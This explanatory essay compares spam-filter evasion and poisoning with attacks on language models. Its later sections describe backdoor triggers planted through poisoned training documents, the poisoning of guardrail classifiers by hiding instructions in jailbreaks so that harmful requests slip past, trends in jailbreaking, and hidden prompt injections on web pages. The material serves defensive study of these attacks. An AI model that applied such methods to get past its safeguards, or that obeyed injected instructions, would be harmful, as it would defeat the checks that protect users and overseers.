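The kind of spam that the last two SpamAssassin releases catch became the most common around 2004. The 2007 release caught almost all of it, yet this kind still made up nearly half of all spam at the end of the study. This is good evidence that many attackers keep to familiar methods. But some of this spam could still get through, because not all mail providers used SpamAssassin or installed each release promptly.

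Guerra and colleagues noticed that SpamAssassin's developers seemed to write rules mainly for kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total. The spam that only the last release catches stayed below 10% until 2007, then grew before that release came out. The group that was hardest to catch fell below 10% in 2001, and the developers mostly ignored it in later releases.

If the developers did work this way, they were using frequency-based ranking, and spammers could have exploited it. Eleven equally common techniques would each make up about 9% of spam, so none would reach the 10% threshold. But the evidence for a threshold comes from only three groups, and one of them fits badly. The kind of spam that took over around 2004 must have been far above 10%, yet the 2005 release caught only 22% of it.

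Removing old filter rules is risky because old spam persists. Guerra and colleagues warn that developers who treat spam as the work of a single opponent who keeps moving on to new tactics may replace old rules with new ones and let the old spam back in. In their results, the 2007 release caught a third of the hardest group, but the 2009 release, which had dropped 253 rules, caught none of it. That group had begun to grow slightly. The share of spam that the 2007 release matched best also rose in 2010, and Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had noticed the newer filter's weakness and returned to an old tactic.

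One suggested defense is to run old and new filters together. This would take more computing power and could block more wanted mail, so developers have a reason to delete rules that no longer seem to catch anything. An AI company faces the same choice when it retrains a classifier. If it trains only on recent jailbreaks, the new classifier may miss old ones that people can still find online.

### Did the filters cause the decline?

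A technique can decline after a new filter release even if the release has no effect. Developers tend to write a rule when a technique is popular, and a popular technique has more room to fall than to rise. Suppose a technique's share of spam follows this course whatever the filters do:

| Month | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spam | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 0% |

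Developers notice the technique in May and release a rule at the end of June. The rule has no effect, even though the technique's average share falls by 70%, from 16.7% in the three months before the release to 5% in the three months after it.

Spam campaigns fade by themselves. Microsoft's *How long does a spam run last, anyways?* (2006) recounts a correct prediction that a wave of messages demanding the firing of the television journalist Dan Rather would last less than ten days. The wave, in September 2004, lasted nine. Stock spam also tended to stop after about a week, possibly because the spammer had sold the shares by then. If one large campaign accounts for most uses of a technique, the technique will nearly disappear when the campaign ends.

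Pu and Webb found that spammers' use of HTML code to disguise words rose in 2003 and declined slowly from the end of that year. They attributed the decline to better filters. Guerra and colleagues found the same pattern in their own archive and thought it supported this explanation, because SpamAssassin first detected these disguises in release 3.0.0, in 2004. But Apache SpamAssassin's *The latest version* dates that release to September 22, about nine months after the decline began, which raises further doubts about the explanation.

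Other filters may have started the decline. *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) analyzed 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos collected between July 2003 and April 2004. One HTML disguise, which broke up suspicious words with invisible comments, was already becoming less common, so the SpamAssassin release can't have set off the decline. Graham-Cumming thought, plausibly, that spammers were responding to better filters and that some had realized their tricks made spam easier to spot.

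Guerra and colleagues' most striking result has a similar problem. They date release 3.2.0 to January 2007, but the Apache Software Foundation (2010) dates it to May. Suppose the kind of spam this release matched best had stayed at 65% through April. It would then have had to average about 12% from May to December to bring the year's average down to 30%, assuming equal amounts of spam each month. Such a sudden drop is possible, but the decline seems more likely to have begun before the release.

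A change in the archive may explain part of the drop. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014), a study of the same archive, reports that the archive received an unusual amount of spam in 2006. One of Guenter's traps accepted mail sent to a whole range of addresses, and most of what it received duplicated other spam. Guenter disabled it after 2006. If the trap mostly attracted the kind of spam that release 3.2.0 was good at matching, disabling it would have reduced that spam's share even if no spammer had changed anything.

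The figures for release 3.3.0 are even less useful for testing cause and effect. Guerra and colleagues date it to June 2009, but the foundation announced it on January 26, 2010, about a month before their data ends. Spammers seem to have used some techniques more after this release began detecting them, but most of that increase must have come before the release.

Release dates are also an imprecise guide because a spammer might have reacted months before or after them. SpamAssassin's developers worked in public, so a spammer could read a rule before its release. Ubuntu User's *SpamAssassin 3.3.0 Splits Off Rules* (2010) reports that users of the 3.2 series could already download new rules separately.

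Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer, tested this with a single rule in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005). The rule detected a particular format in the hidden lines that separate the parts of an email. It matched 17.5% of the project's spam from January 2004 to May 2005 and no wanted mail. A contributor proposed the rule publicly on May 15, 2004, and the September release included it.

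Matches stayed about level for four months from late May, although they should have fallen if spammers had been reading the public code. They declined a little after the release and then very slowly, and the rule still caught a good portion of spam in May 2005. Mason offered two explanations for the slow response. Many spammers may have used pirated mailing software and been unable to get updates. SpamAssassin may also have been a minor target compared with AOL's filters, which protected a huge number of potential customers.

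This is better evidence than a comparison of yearly averages, because Mason knew when the rule became public and counted its matches in two-hour periods. But it covers only one rule, and Mason chose it to show that very successful rules can last a long time, so a rule that spammers evaded within a week would not have been a suitable example.

The studies together suggest that filters drove out some techniques, though more slowly than Guerra and colleagues imply. Most techniques declined after SpamAssassin began to detect them. Forged message IDs, which were easy to change, nearly vanished, while signs that a message came from a home connection, which were hard to remove, became more common. Fashion alone would not explain that difference. The growth of botnets might explain much of it, and there are too few examples to settle whether filters caused it.

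If spammers responded slowly because SpamAssassin was a minor target, their behavior is a poor guide to how attackers respond to AI guardrails, since someone trying to jailbreak a hosted model can't ignore that model's guardrail.

### How fast spam changes

In *The Myth of Spam Volatility*, presented at a conference at MIT in January 2004, Terry Sullivan challenged the idea that spammers constantly change their methods. The data came from Thomas Juntunen, who had kept every spam message received since late 2000. Juntunen (2004) wrote on a mailing list for filter developers that about 12,000 messages had gone through SpamAssassin with its default rules. According to Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan's analysis covered 2,500 messages.

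Sullivan analyzed the rule results using principal component analysis, which combines many measurements into a few summary scores while keeping as much of the variation between messages as possible. Two scores captured 86% of the information. The score that accounted for 70% did not change over time, while the one that accounted for 16% did. Sullivan concluded that spam evolves slowly.

In Sullivan's data, messages from the same period differed from one another much more than typical spam differed from year to year. But Sullivan measured every message with one version of SpamAssassin, which detects only features its developers thought of, so a new trick that no rule covered would not have appeared in the results.

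Small changes can also beat a filter. Irwin and Friedman found that the average spam message matched about nine rules. If a message scores 6 points and the threshold is 5, a spammer can get it through by removing one feature worth slightly more than a point. The other eight features can stay the same for years. Spam can therefore change slowly overall even if spammers respond quickly to rules that cost them money.

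The filter had to keep changing to stay as effective. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that the filter's effectiveness had not changed substantially over two years, during which both spam and the filter evolved.

Wang and colleagues studied a longer period, using 5.5 million messages from 1998 to 2013, and found that the subject matter of spam changed faster than Sullivan's results might suggest. They had software group words that often appeared together into ten topics. Business news was the most common topic until 2004. Then the leading topic changed repeatedly, from software to sexual products, free offers, medicines and others. By the end of the period, it was account information, often in messages that imitated social networks.

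Some formats declined and then became common again. HTML was especially common in 2003, 2007 and 2009 but dipped in 2006 and 2008. Web links peaked in 2004, 2008 and 2012. Most spam used a simple text format before 2003, about half did for most of the next seven years, and about 80% did in 2013. By contrast, spammers used the "Cc" and "Bcc" fields much less after 2010 than around 2000. Wang and colleagues think this was partly because filters had started counting recipients.

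Spammers also updated old tricks. One was to hide innocent words by making them the same color as the background. Graham-Cumming describes how spammers revived it in 2004 by using malformed color codes, which Internet Explorer displayed as ordinary colors but a filter might misread. Filters needed a new rule to catch the revived version, but removing the original rule because it no longer matched anything would have been a mistake if some spammers still had the old version.

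It is harder to tell why some formats returned in Wang and colleagues' data. A format might have come back because filters had stopped checking for it, because a different group of spammers had become more active, or because Guenter's traps had reached new mailing lists. Wang and colleagues charted when each format was common but did not compare the peaks with changes to particular filters.

The archive also seems to have missed the largest known change of channel, the move to image spam. Wang and colleagues found image attachments in less than 5% of its messages in every year, but Symantec found that image spam peaked at about half of all spam in 2007 and was still above 5% that September. Different ways of counting may explain some of the gap, but Guenter's traps probably received much less image spam than ordinary users did.

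## Bayesian filter poisoning in experiments and in real spam

A Bayesian spam filter keeps learning from the mail it receives, so its training data gives attackers a channel that they don't have with fixed rules, which change only when a developer rewrites them. From 2004 onwards, researchers showed that attackers could do serious damage by poisoning this data. If such experiments predict what attackers will do, spammers should have started poisoning filters soon afterwards.

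### Evasion and poisoning

People use "Bayesian poisoning" to mean two attacks. Evasion disguises one message without changing the filter. Poisoning corrupts what the filter learns, so it also affects later messages, including ones the attacker didn't send.

In the earlier example of a Bayesian filter, the odds that a message was spam were 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. The spammer could evade the filter by adding two innocent words, each ten times as likely to appear in wanted mail as in spam.

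odds with one innocent word = 16 / 10 = 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62%

odds with two innocent words = 1.6 / 10 = 0.16 to 1, a probability of 14%

Poisoning changes the ratios themselves. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 wanted ones, and a certain word appeared in 1 of the spam messages and 10 of the wanted ones. An attacker then sends 100 messages containing this word, and the user correctly marks them all as spam.

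share of wanted mail with the word = 10 / 5,000 = 0.2%

share of spam with the word = 101 / 5,100 ≈ 2%

The word used to be ten times as likely to appear in wanted mail as in spam, and now it is about ten times as likely to appear in spam as in wanted mail. If it is the only informative word in a wanted message, the filter's estimate of the probability that the message is spam rises from 9% to 91%. The attack works even though the filter kept all 100 messages out of the inbox.

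A single message can both evade a spam filter and corrupt what it learns. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes such an attack on POPFile, a free filter that counted every repetition of a word. Repeating one common word many times could get a spam message past the filter, and for long-time users, between 50% and 80% of the most common English words would have worked. When the user corrected the mistake, the filter learned that the common word was a strong sign of spam. After three such corrections, with words chosen to make it block legitimate mail, the filter blocked a friendly note that ended by wishing the reader a nice weekend. Limiting how often the filter counts a word in one message would prevent this.

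### Choosing the innocent words

Graham argued in 2002 that evasion would be difficult because the most innocent words in a person's mail are things like friends' names, which spammers can't know. Graham-Cumming's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* describes an early test in which random words were added to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered copies were delivered. Graham-Cumming then used hidden images to detect when a message had been opened. After 10,000 messages to one user, this feedback revealed a small set of words that could get spam through. A mail program that doesn't load remote images cuts off the feedback.

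Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on mail from public collections of 3,000 spam and 3,000 wanted messages. They took one short spam message that both filters caught and added different numbers of words to it, making 1,000 versions for each number. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes caught far fewer, especially when the added words came from a list of common English words instead of a dictionary.

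| Words added | Versions accepted as wanted mail, dictionary words | Versions accepted as wanted mail, common words |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| 100 | 0 of 1,000 | 943 of 1,000 |
| 200 | 269 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 400 | 858 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

Adding even 50 common words moved 984 of the 1,000 versions from "spam" to "unsure". Training SpamBayes on the original message helped only a little, since it still accepted 735 of the versions with 100 common words. But all these results come from variations on one message. Graham-Cumming also reports the criticism that the test emails had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters use heavily.

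In a larger experiment, reported in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained a simple Bayesian filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled as spam or wanted. A maximum entropy filter sets the weights of all words together to separate spam from wanted mail as well as possible. They then calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through each filter.

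| How the spammer chooses words | Bayesian filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes mail look more like spam | Makes mail look more like spam |
| Common words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 |
| Feedback from about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Feedback from about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

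Random words backfired because spammers were already padding their messages with them, so the filters had learned to associate obscure words with spam. Wittel and Wu may have got a different result for random words because their filters had learned from different mail. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the Bayesian filter before the attack, but it was easier to beat with feedback, so a company that compared the two only on ordinary spam would have picked the more vulnerable filter.

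Feedback from a filter is more valuable to a spammer when the filter protects more people. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails past a filter, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guarded only 1,000 accounts. This supports Graham's preference for personal filters. It also suggests that spammers would put the most effort into attacking the largest providers' filters.

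The only effective defense Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. Attacks that used feedback reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% to nearly 100%. After retraining on messages padded with words from the same lists, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the spammer in this test did not look for new words after the retraining, and Lowd and Meek could only hope that real filters would retrain faster than spammers could find new lists.

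### How poisoning blocks wanted mail

Retraining also gives the attacker a chance to poison the filter. In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) added 100 common words to the body of every spam message in the small collection that Dalvi and colleagues also used. They then trained and tested a Bayesian filter on the altered collection. The share of messages marked as spam that really were spam fell from 85% to 67%, which means the filter blocked roughly 235 of the 2,412 wanted messages instead of roughly 90. It also caught all the spam, slightly more than before.

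Nelson and colleagues tried to do as much damage as possible with few messages. They assumed that an organization regularly retrains SpamBayes on everyone's mail and that it correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam. The attacker fills these messages with words likely to appear in wanted mail. When 101 of about 10,000 training messages (1%) were attack messages, the filter misclassified 36% of wanted mail.

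The attack was larger than the 1% figure makes it sound. Each message contained tens of thousands of words, and at 2% of the training set, the attack messages contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined. An administrator who checked message sizes would probably have noticed. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adapt to such checks but did not test this.

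Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, which tries to block one particular email. For example, a contractor might send a customer spam containing words likely to appear in a competitor's bid, so that the customer's filter blocks the bid. They ran the attack against 20 randomly chosen emails, using 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who could guess most of the words in the target email kept it out of the inbox about 90% of the time. Guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

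Under both attacks, the filter still catches about as much spam as before, but it becomes useless because it also treats wanted messages as spam (false positives). A user who keeps losing real mail has to search the spam folder or switch the filter off, and sees the spam either way. Messages marked "unsure" are almost as harmful, because the user has to read them to find the wanted ones.

Nelson and colleagues proposed two defenses, one of which checks each message before the filter learns from it. This defense trains small filters with and without the message and compares their mistakes. It caught every message from the broad attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not recognize the focused attack, because that attack targets an email that hasn't arrived yet and so isn't among the messages used for the check.

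The other defense adjusts the filter's thresholds after each round of training. If poisoning raises every message's score, a higher threshold should still separate spam from wanted mail. In the test, the filter no longer marked any wanted mail as spam. But even when attack messages were only 1% of the inbox, it classified almost all of the spam as "unsure", so users would have had to sort the spam themselves.

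### Why spammers might leave a working attack alone

By 2006, filter vendors disagreed about whether Bayesian poisoning was a real problem, and Graham-Cumming noted in his review that their opinions matched their products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian one, said it had little effect. Graham-Cumming also had a stake in the answer because he worked on the Bayesian filter POPFile. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

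That verdict rests on experiments, not on counts of what spammers did. One experiment tested a new attack by Graham-Cumming, which flooded the filter with meaningless messages to make spammy words look less spammy. Getting 101 more spam messages delivered took 341,700 extra messages, or about 3,400 for each one. The attack also made the filter slightly better at recognizing wanted mail.

Spammers did try evasion. Process Software said that padding appeared very frequently in spam even though it seldom worked, and attackers still use it. Cisco Talos, a security research group, monitored emails with hidden irrelevant text from March 2024 to July 2025 and found that the technique became more common. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million attacks since April in one phishing campaign that used such text. Barracuda adds that attackers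 increasingly use it to confuse filters based on language models. But Cisco Talos found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate email, so the hidden content can again help filters identify spam.

Stern and colleagues gave several reasons why spammers might not bother to poison filters by adding words. The added words make the spammer's own messages easier to catch, so each spammer does better by leaving the poisoning to others. If 50 spammers write to the same people and one of them ruins the filters, all 50 benefit, but only the one who did it has more messages caught along the way. They compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each person gains more by not doing so.

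Poisoning is also slow when a filter has learned from a lot of clean mail. In the earlier example, 100 messages reversed the meaning of a word because the filter had been trained on only 10,000 messages. If it had been trained on 100,000, with the word just as rare, the same attack would have left the word almost neutral. Stern and colleagues expected new filters to be more vulnerable for this reason.

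Wittel and Wu expected spammers to adopt a new method only if the gain seemed greater than the effort, which fits the economic model of how attackers choose a channel. Around 2006, a spammer could rent a botnet or put the message in a picture and see results within days. Ruining thousands of personal filters would have taken months and also helped competing spammers.

The focused attack avoids the problem of shared benefits because a contractor who blocks a competitor's bid keeps the whole gain. But the attacker has to know a good deal about an email that hasn't been written yet, and few spammers care about blocking a single email. If anyone used this attack, the victim probably never noticed the missing email.

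### Poisoning by vote

Spammers did eventually poison filters, but with a different method from the one most researchers had tested. Large webmail providers let users mark messages as "spam" or "not spam" and train their filters on these votes. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at one of these providers in *Spam or ham?*. Spammers were using bots to control hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on their own messages, which let the computers sending the spam operate for longer. The researchers' method identified 1.1 million possibly hijacked accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

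Google saw the same kind of attack on Gmail. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Gmail faced at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Attackers also abused reporting tools to get a competitor's content penalized, which resembles the focused attack.

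Nelson and colleagues assumed that an attacker could choose the words in a message but not its label. They noted that control over labels might allow more powerful attacks, and spammers with hijacked accounts had that control. Most of the reasons not to poison a filter also don't apply to voting. It helps the spammer's own messages rather than everyone's, one filter covers millions of inboxes, and spammers already had hijacked accounts for sending spam.

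These reports show that spammers tried to poison large filters, repeatedly in Gmail's case, but neither gives the amount of extra spam that reached users. The repeated attempts suggest that the spammers expected some benefit, but they could also mean that each attempt failed and the spammers had to start again. Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, comparing a new classifier with the old one on the same mail, and requiring it to pass a fixed set of test cases before it goes into use. The per-user limit becomes less effective as attackers hijack more accounts.

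The experiments therefore predicted the general weakness better than they predicted the attack spammers actually used. A defender in 2008 who prepared only for messages stuffed with dictionary words would have guarded against a method that spammers had little reason to use, and might have left the voting button undefended. Experiments on other machine-learning systems call for similar caution. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) found that reported success against image classifiers often depended on specific and sometimes unrealistic test conditions. It also cites a survey in which 28 organizations feared poisoning significantly more than other attacks on machine learning.

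### Poisoning language models and their guardrails

Clean training data dilutes the poison in a Bayesian filter, but it may not protect a language model in the same way. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on this so far, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to teach each model to produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase.

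With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on every model size tested, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably on any model. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they trained a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the other training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

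Making a model produce gibberish does not show that an attacker could make a finished product dangerous. Souly and colleagues did not test whether poison from the first stage of training survives realistic safety training, and further training on clean data weakened it somewhat. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. It also argues that attackers mainly struggle to get any chosen document into the training data at all, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

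That difficulty may not be very great. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that attackers could alter a substantial part of some public datasets at a reasonable cost, and proposed inexpensive defenses. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from the same research that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text might be open to manipulation. However, developers can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it, which gives them one advantage.

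Guardrails that learn from recent attacks are closer to a spam filter. In a method called Rapid Response, a company collects jailbreaks that got past its classifier, has a language model write variations on them, and retrains the classifier on the results. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic uses this method in its safeguards. They found that an attacker could hide instructions in a jailbreak to make the language model write poisoned examples instead. Eighteen such jailbreaks were enough to poison 1% of a 6,000-example training set.

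Like Nelson and colleagues, they let the attacker influence only examples labeled as attacks, and they could also cause false positives. A classifier poisoned to block questions about professional law blocked 98% of them. Across five targeted subjects, an average of 78% of harmless questions were blocked, compared with about 5% in other subjects. An attacker could use such poisoning to make a competitor's product useless for certain customers, or to pressure a company into loosening its guardrail.

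Huang and colleagues also caused false negatives, which the attacks on SpamBayes did not do. They taught the classifier to associate a harmless theme with safety, then added that theme to harmful requests. With one theme, the share of harmful requests that the classifier missed rose from 6% to 87%, and with another it reached 96%. The attack was less successful on requests already disguised as jailbreaks, of which the classifier missed 55% with the first theme.

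Two defenses helped. A separate model that screened incoming jailbreaks missed about 10% of the poisoned ones, or roughly 2 in 18, and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others. When a model trained to resist hidden instructions wrote the variations, false positives on legal questions fell from 98% to zero. But Huang and colleagues tested this defense only with attacks they had written in advance, and expect an adaptive attacker to do better.

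The experiment used a public classifier from Meta and variations written by Google's Gemini models, so it does not show that the attack would work on Anthropic's system. It also assumed the company would select the attacker's jailbreaks for retraining. Poisoning would be harder if the company checked these examples by hand than if its detector were retrained on its own classifications, like the detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025).

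Most people who want a forbidden answer have little reason to poison a guardrail, because they would have to wait for the next retraining, and they could try another model immediately. An organized group that wants lasting access to the strongest model has more reason to do it. A hidden theme that gets requests past the guardrail would help only the people who know about it, whereas a spammer who ruined a Bayesian filter by adding words helped every other spammer. The group could keep using the theme until the company noticed or retrained the classifier on clean data. Such a group would resemble the spammers who kept trying to poison Gmail's filter, since both can gain a lot from corrupting one central system.

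## How real attacks on language models have changed since guardrails were deployed

People type jailbreaks into private conversations, so researchers outside AI companies can't collect them the way spam researchers collected spam, by setting up trap addresses and reading whatever arrived. Outsiders instead learn about real attacks on language models from votes on a website for sharing jailbreaks, public collections of chats, web pages with hidden instructions, and logs that criminals carelessly left online.

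### The jailbreaks of 2023

JailbreakChat was a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. Each jailbreak was reusable text that a user could combine with any forbidden request. *JailbreaksOverTime*, by Julien Piet and colleagues, tracks 76 of these jailbreaks from February to December 2023 using 188 archived copies of the site.

The votes measure how popular a jailbreak was but not how often people used it, so Piet and colleagues simulated its use. They drew ten jailbreaks at random for each day. About half of the draws imitated novices, who choose a jailbreak in proportion to its total votes. The others imitated experienced users, who choose in proportion to how fast a jailbreak is gaining votes. Suppose the site lists only two jailbreaks, an old one with 300 votes that gains 1 a day and a new one with 100 votes that gains 9 a day. A simulated novice would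 choose the old one 75% of the time, while a simulated experienced user would choose the new one 90% of the time.

chance of drawing the new jailbreak = 50% × 100/400 + 50% × 9/10 = 57.5%

This produced 3,000 attacks, nearly 40 per jailbreak on average. Piet and colleagues added about 900 dated jailbreaks posted on forums and prompt-sharing sites, bringing the total to 3,900. They then mixed in 19,650 ordinary requests.

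One detector was trained on the first month of data and never updated. The share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Over the whole period it missed about 4% of attacks, while a detector retrained every week on its own verdicts missed about 0.3%. Both were set to flag 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests by mistake. Retraining on labels from people who had checked every message worked no better.

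A detector can train on its own labels in this way only if attacks change gradually. If it recognizes most examples of a slightly new style, it can learn to catch the rest, but if it labels a completely new style as ordinary requests, it learns that the style is harmless. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak absent from their data. Among jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer from a model, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Its success on the main data therefore depended on jailbreakers changing their methods slowly in 2023.

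Piet and colleagues think jailbreaks changed because AI companies trained their models to resist the known ones. This is plausible, since people voted for jailbreaks that worked. But some of the change in the simulation comes from its assumption that half of all users follow trends. The simulation also introduced each jailbreak on the day its vote count peaked, which made new ones appear more suddenly than they really did.

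Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. The 5.5% therefore reflects changes in technique by attackers who knew nothing about the detector, and laboratory tests with adaptive attackers produce much higher failure rates. Every attack in the data was a single text message, so the study could show changes of technique but not a move to images, long conversations or another model.

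### Attacks that did not get more complicated

If guardrails make attackers work harder, their messages should become more elaborate over time. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) looked for this trend in 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, two of them from events at the DEF CON hacking conference. It sampled about 104,000 of the conversations and measured a dozen properties of the messages, including length, vocabulary variety, reading difficulty and how well the text compresses.

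Jailbreak attempts turned out to be about as complex as ordinary messages. The largest difference was in length, where successful jailbreaks scored 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1:

score = chance that a random jailbreak message is longer than a random ordinary one − chance that it is shorter

Ignoring ties, the jailbreak message is longer 60% of the time. Nearly all the other differences were negligible.

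Creo and colleagues' evidence about change over time comes from only one of the collections, WildChat, which contains nearly a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In June 2023, the models' answers became noticeably less toxic, and they largely stayed that way. The researchers attribute this to OpenAI's updates to the models. Users' messages remained about as toxic and as complex as before.

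This is the closest these records come to a before-and-after test of a guardrail on a real chatbot, and it suggests that users kept trying in the same way. However, the data compares months rather than tracking individual users, so newcomers may have replaced people who quit.

The definition of a jailbreak is a bigger problem. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempt if software rated the user's words as toxic, and as a success if the answer was toxic too. The study therefore counted a user who swore at the chatbot as an attacker, but not one who politely asked for malware and got it. If some users responded to the update by wording their requests more innocently, the study would have classed their conversations as "normal", and the remaining attempts would have looked the same as before.

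Creo and colleagues conclude that there is a practical limit to how complex ordinary users' jailbreaks get, and that the supposed arms race is not escalating. They worry that researchers could upset this balance by publishing more sophisticated attacks for others to copy. Their finding is compatible with that of Piet and colleagues, because a new jailbreak can differ from an old one without being more complex. For example, replacing one role-playing story with another of the same length may be enough to fool a detector that has seen only the old story.

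### Would a change of channel look like complexity?

Most changes of channel would not raise the complexity of what a user types, and some would lower it.

| What the attacker does | Likely effect on the typed messages |
|---|---|
| Disguises the request as coded or garbled text | They become less predictable, so complexity rises |
| Puts the request in a picture | They become shorter and simpler |
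| Puts the request in a document or web page that the model reads | They become shorter and simpler |
| Spreads the request over a long conversation | Each message becomes simpler, though there are more of them |
| Uses another company's model | They disappear from the data |

Only the disguise in the top row, a change of technique, would clearly register as growing complexity. The long conversation might show up in measurements of length. Similarly, a researcher who measured only the words in spam during 2006 would have missed most of what spammers were doing with pictures. The WildChat results are therefore fairly good evidence that jailbreakers did not write more elaborate text in 2023, but they provide almost no evidence about whether anyone changed channels.

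### Instructions hidden in web pages

In April 2026, two teams published searches of the web for indirect prompt injections. Both used Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of billions of web pages each month.

Google searched the archive for phrases typical of prompt injections, used its Gemini model to assess whether each match was out of place on the page, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the tone of the AI's answer. Others were meant to promote a business or keep AI systems away, in one case by directing them to a page that never finishes loading.

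A small number were malicious, meaning they tried to steal data or destroy files. These increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, they would triple in a year. But Google gave no counts, so the increase could have been from 25 cases to 33. The monthly snapshots contain between 2 and 3 billion pages, so a larger snapshot could account for some of the rise. Google found little sophistication and few signs that attackers were using the data-stealing methods security researchers had published in 2025.

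In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) provide the counts that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 suspicious phrases, checked the matches, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in a million. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected computers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts, roughly equivalent to websites. One injection can have several aims.

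| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

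About 81% of the injections in Common Crawl came from the websites' own operators rather than from criminals, and many of these operators seem to have wanted to keep AI companies from collecting their content. Few people wrote their own wording, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Proofpoint saw similar copying among criminals who use email.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the hidden instructions by giving 13 models 100 pages to summarize, each page in four formats. Small models followed the instructions 8% of the time when they received only the page's plain text. Closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series followed them in 0.6% of all trials. Most of these injections would probably fail against a leading model, though an assistant that can send email or run code might behave differently from a model writing a summary.

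Both searches relied on known phrases in text, so they would miss new wordings and instructions inside images. They would also miss injections on most social media. The true number of injections is higher than the searches found, and the attacks they missed may be the most skillful.

### Displaced attacks or more targets?

The aims of the injections make it unlikely that Google's 32% figure reflects displacement, with better guardrails against jailbreaks pushing attackers towards the web. Someone who wants a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon gains nothing from hiding instructions on a web page for other people's assistants. Similarly, hijackers who wanted to reach Cuba had little reason to switch to kidnapping, because it wouldn't get them there.

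The dates also count against displacement. Khodayari and colleagues looked up archived copies of the 9,676 Common Crawl pages and found injections on 5,672 of them a year earlier, in October 2024. No guardrail introduced after that date can have caused those. The figure also limits how fast this kind of injection could have spread:

largest possible growth in a year = 9,676 / 5,672 − 1 ≈ 71%

The real growth was lower than calculated if some website operators removed their injections during the year, because those pages would have been in the earlier total but not the later one. The calculation covers all injections, so the small number of malicious ones could still have grown much faster.

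Google attributes the rise in malicious injections to two changes. AI systems can now do more, which makes them better targets, and attackers can use AI to automate their work. Previously, attackers regarded these attacks as exotic and difficult, and AI systems often failed to carry out the malicious action even when an attack fooled them. Google expects both changes to make the attacks more common and more sophisticated, and neither change depends on attackers having been blocked elsewhere.

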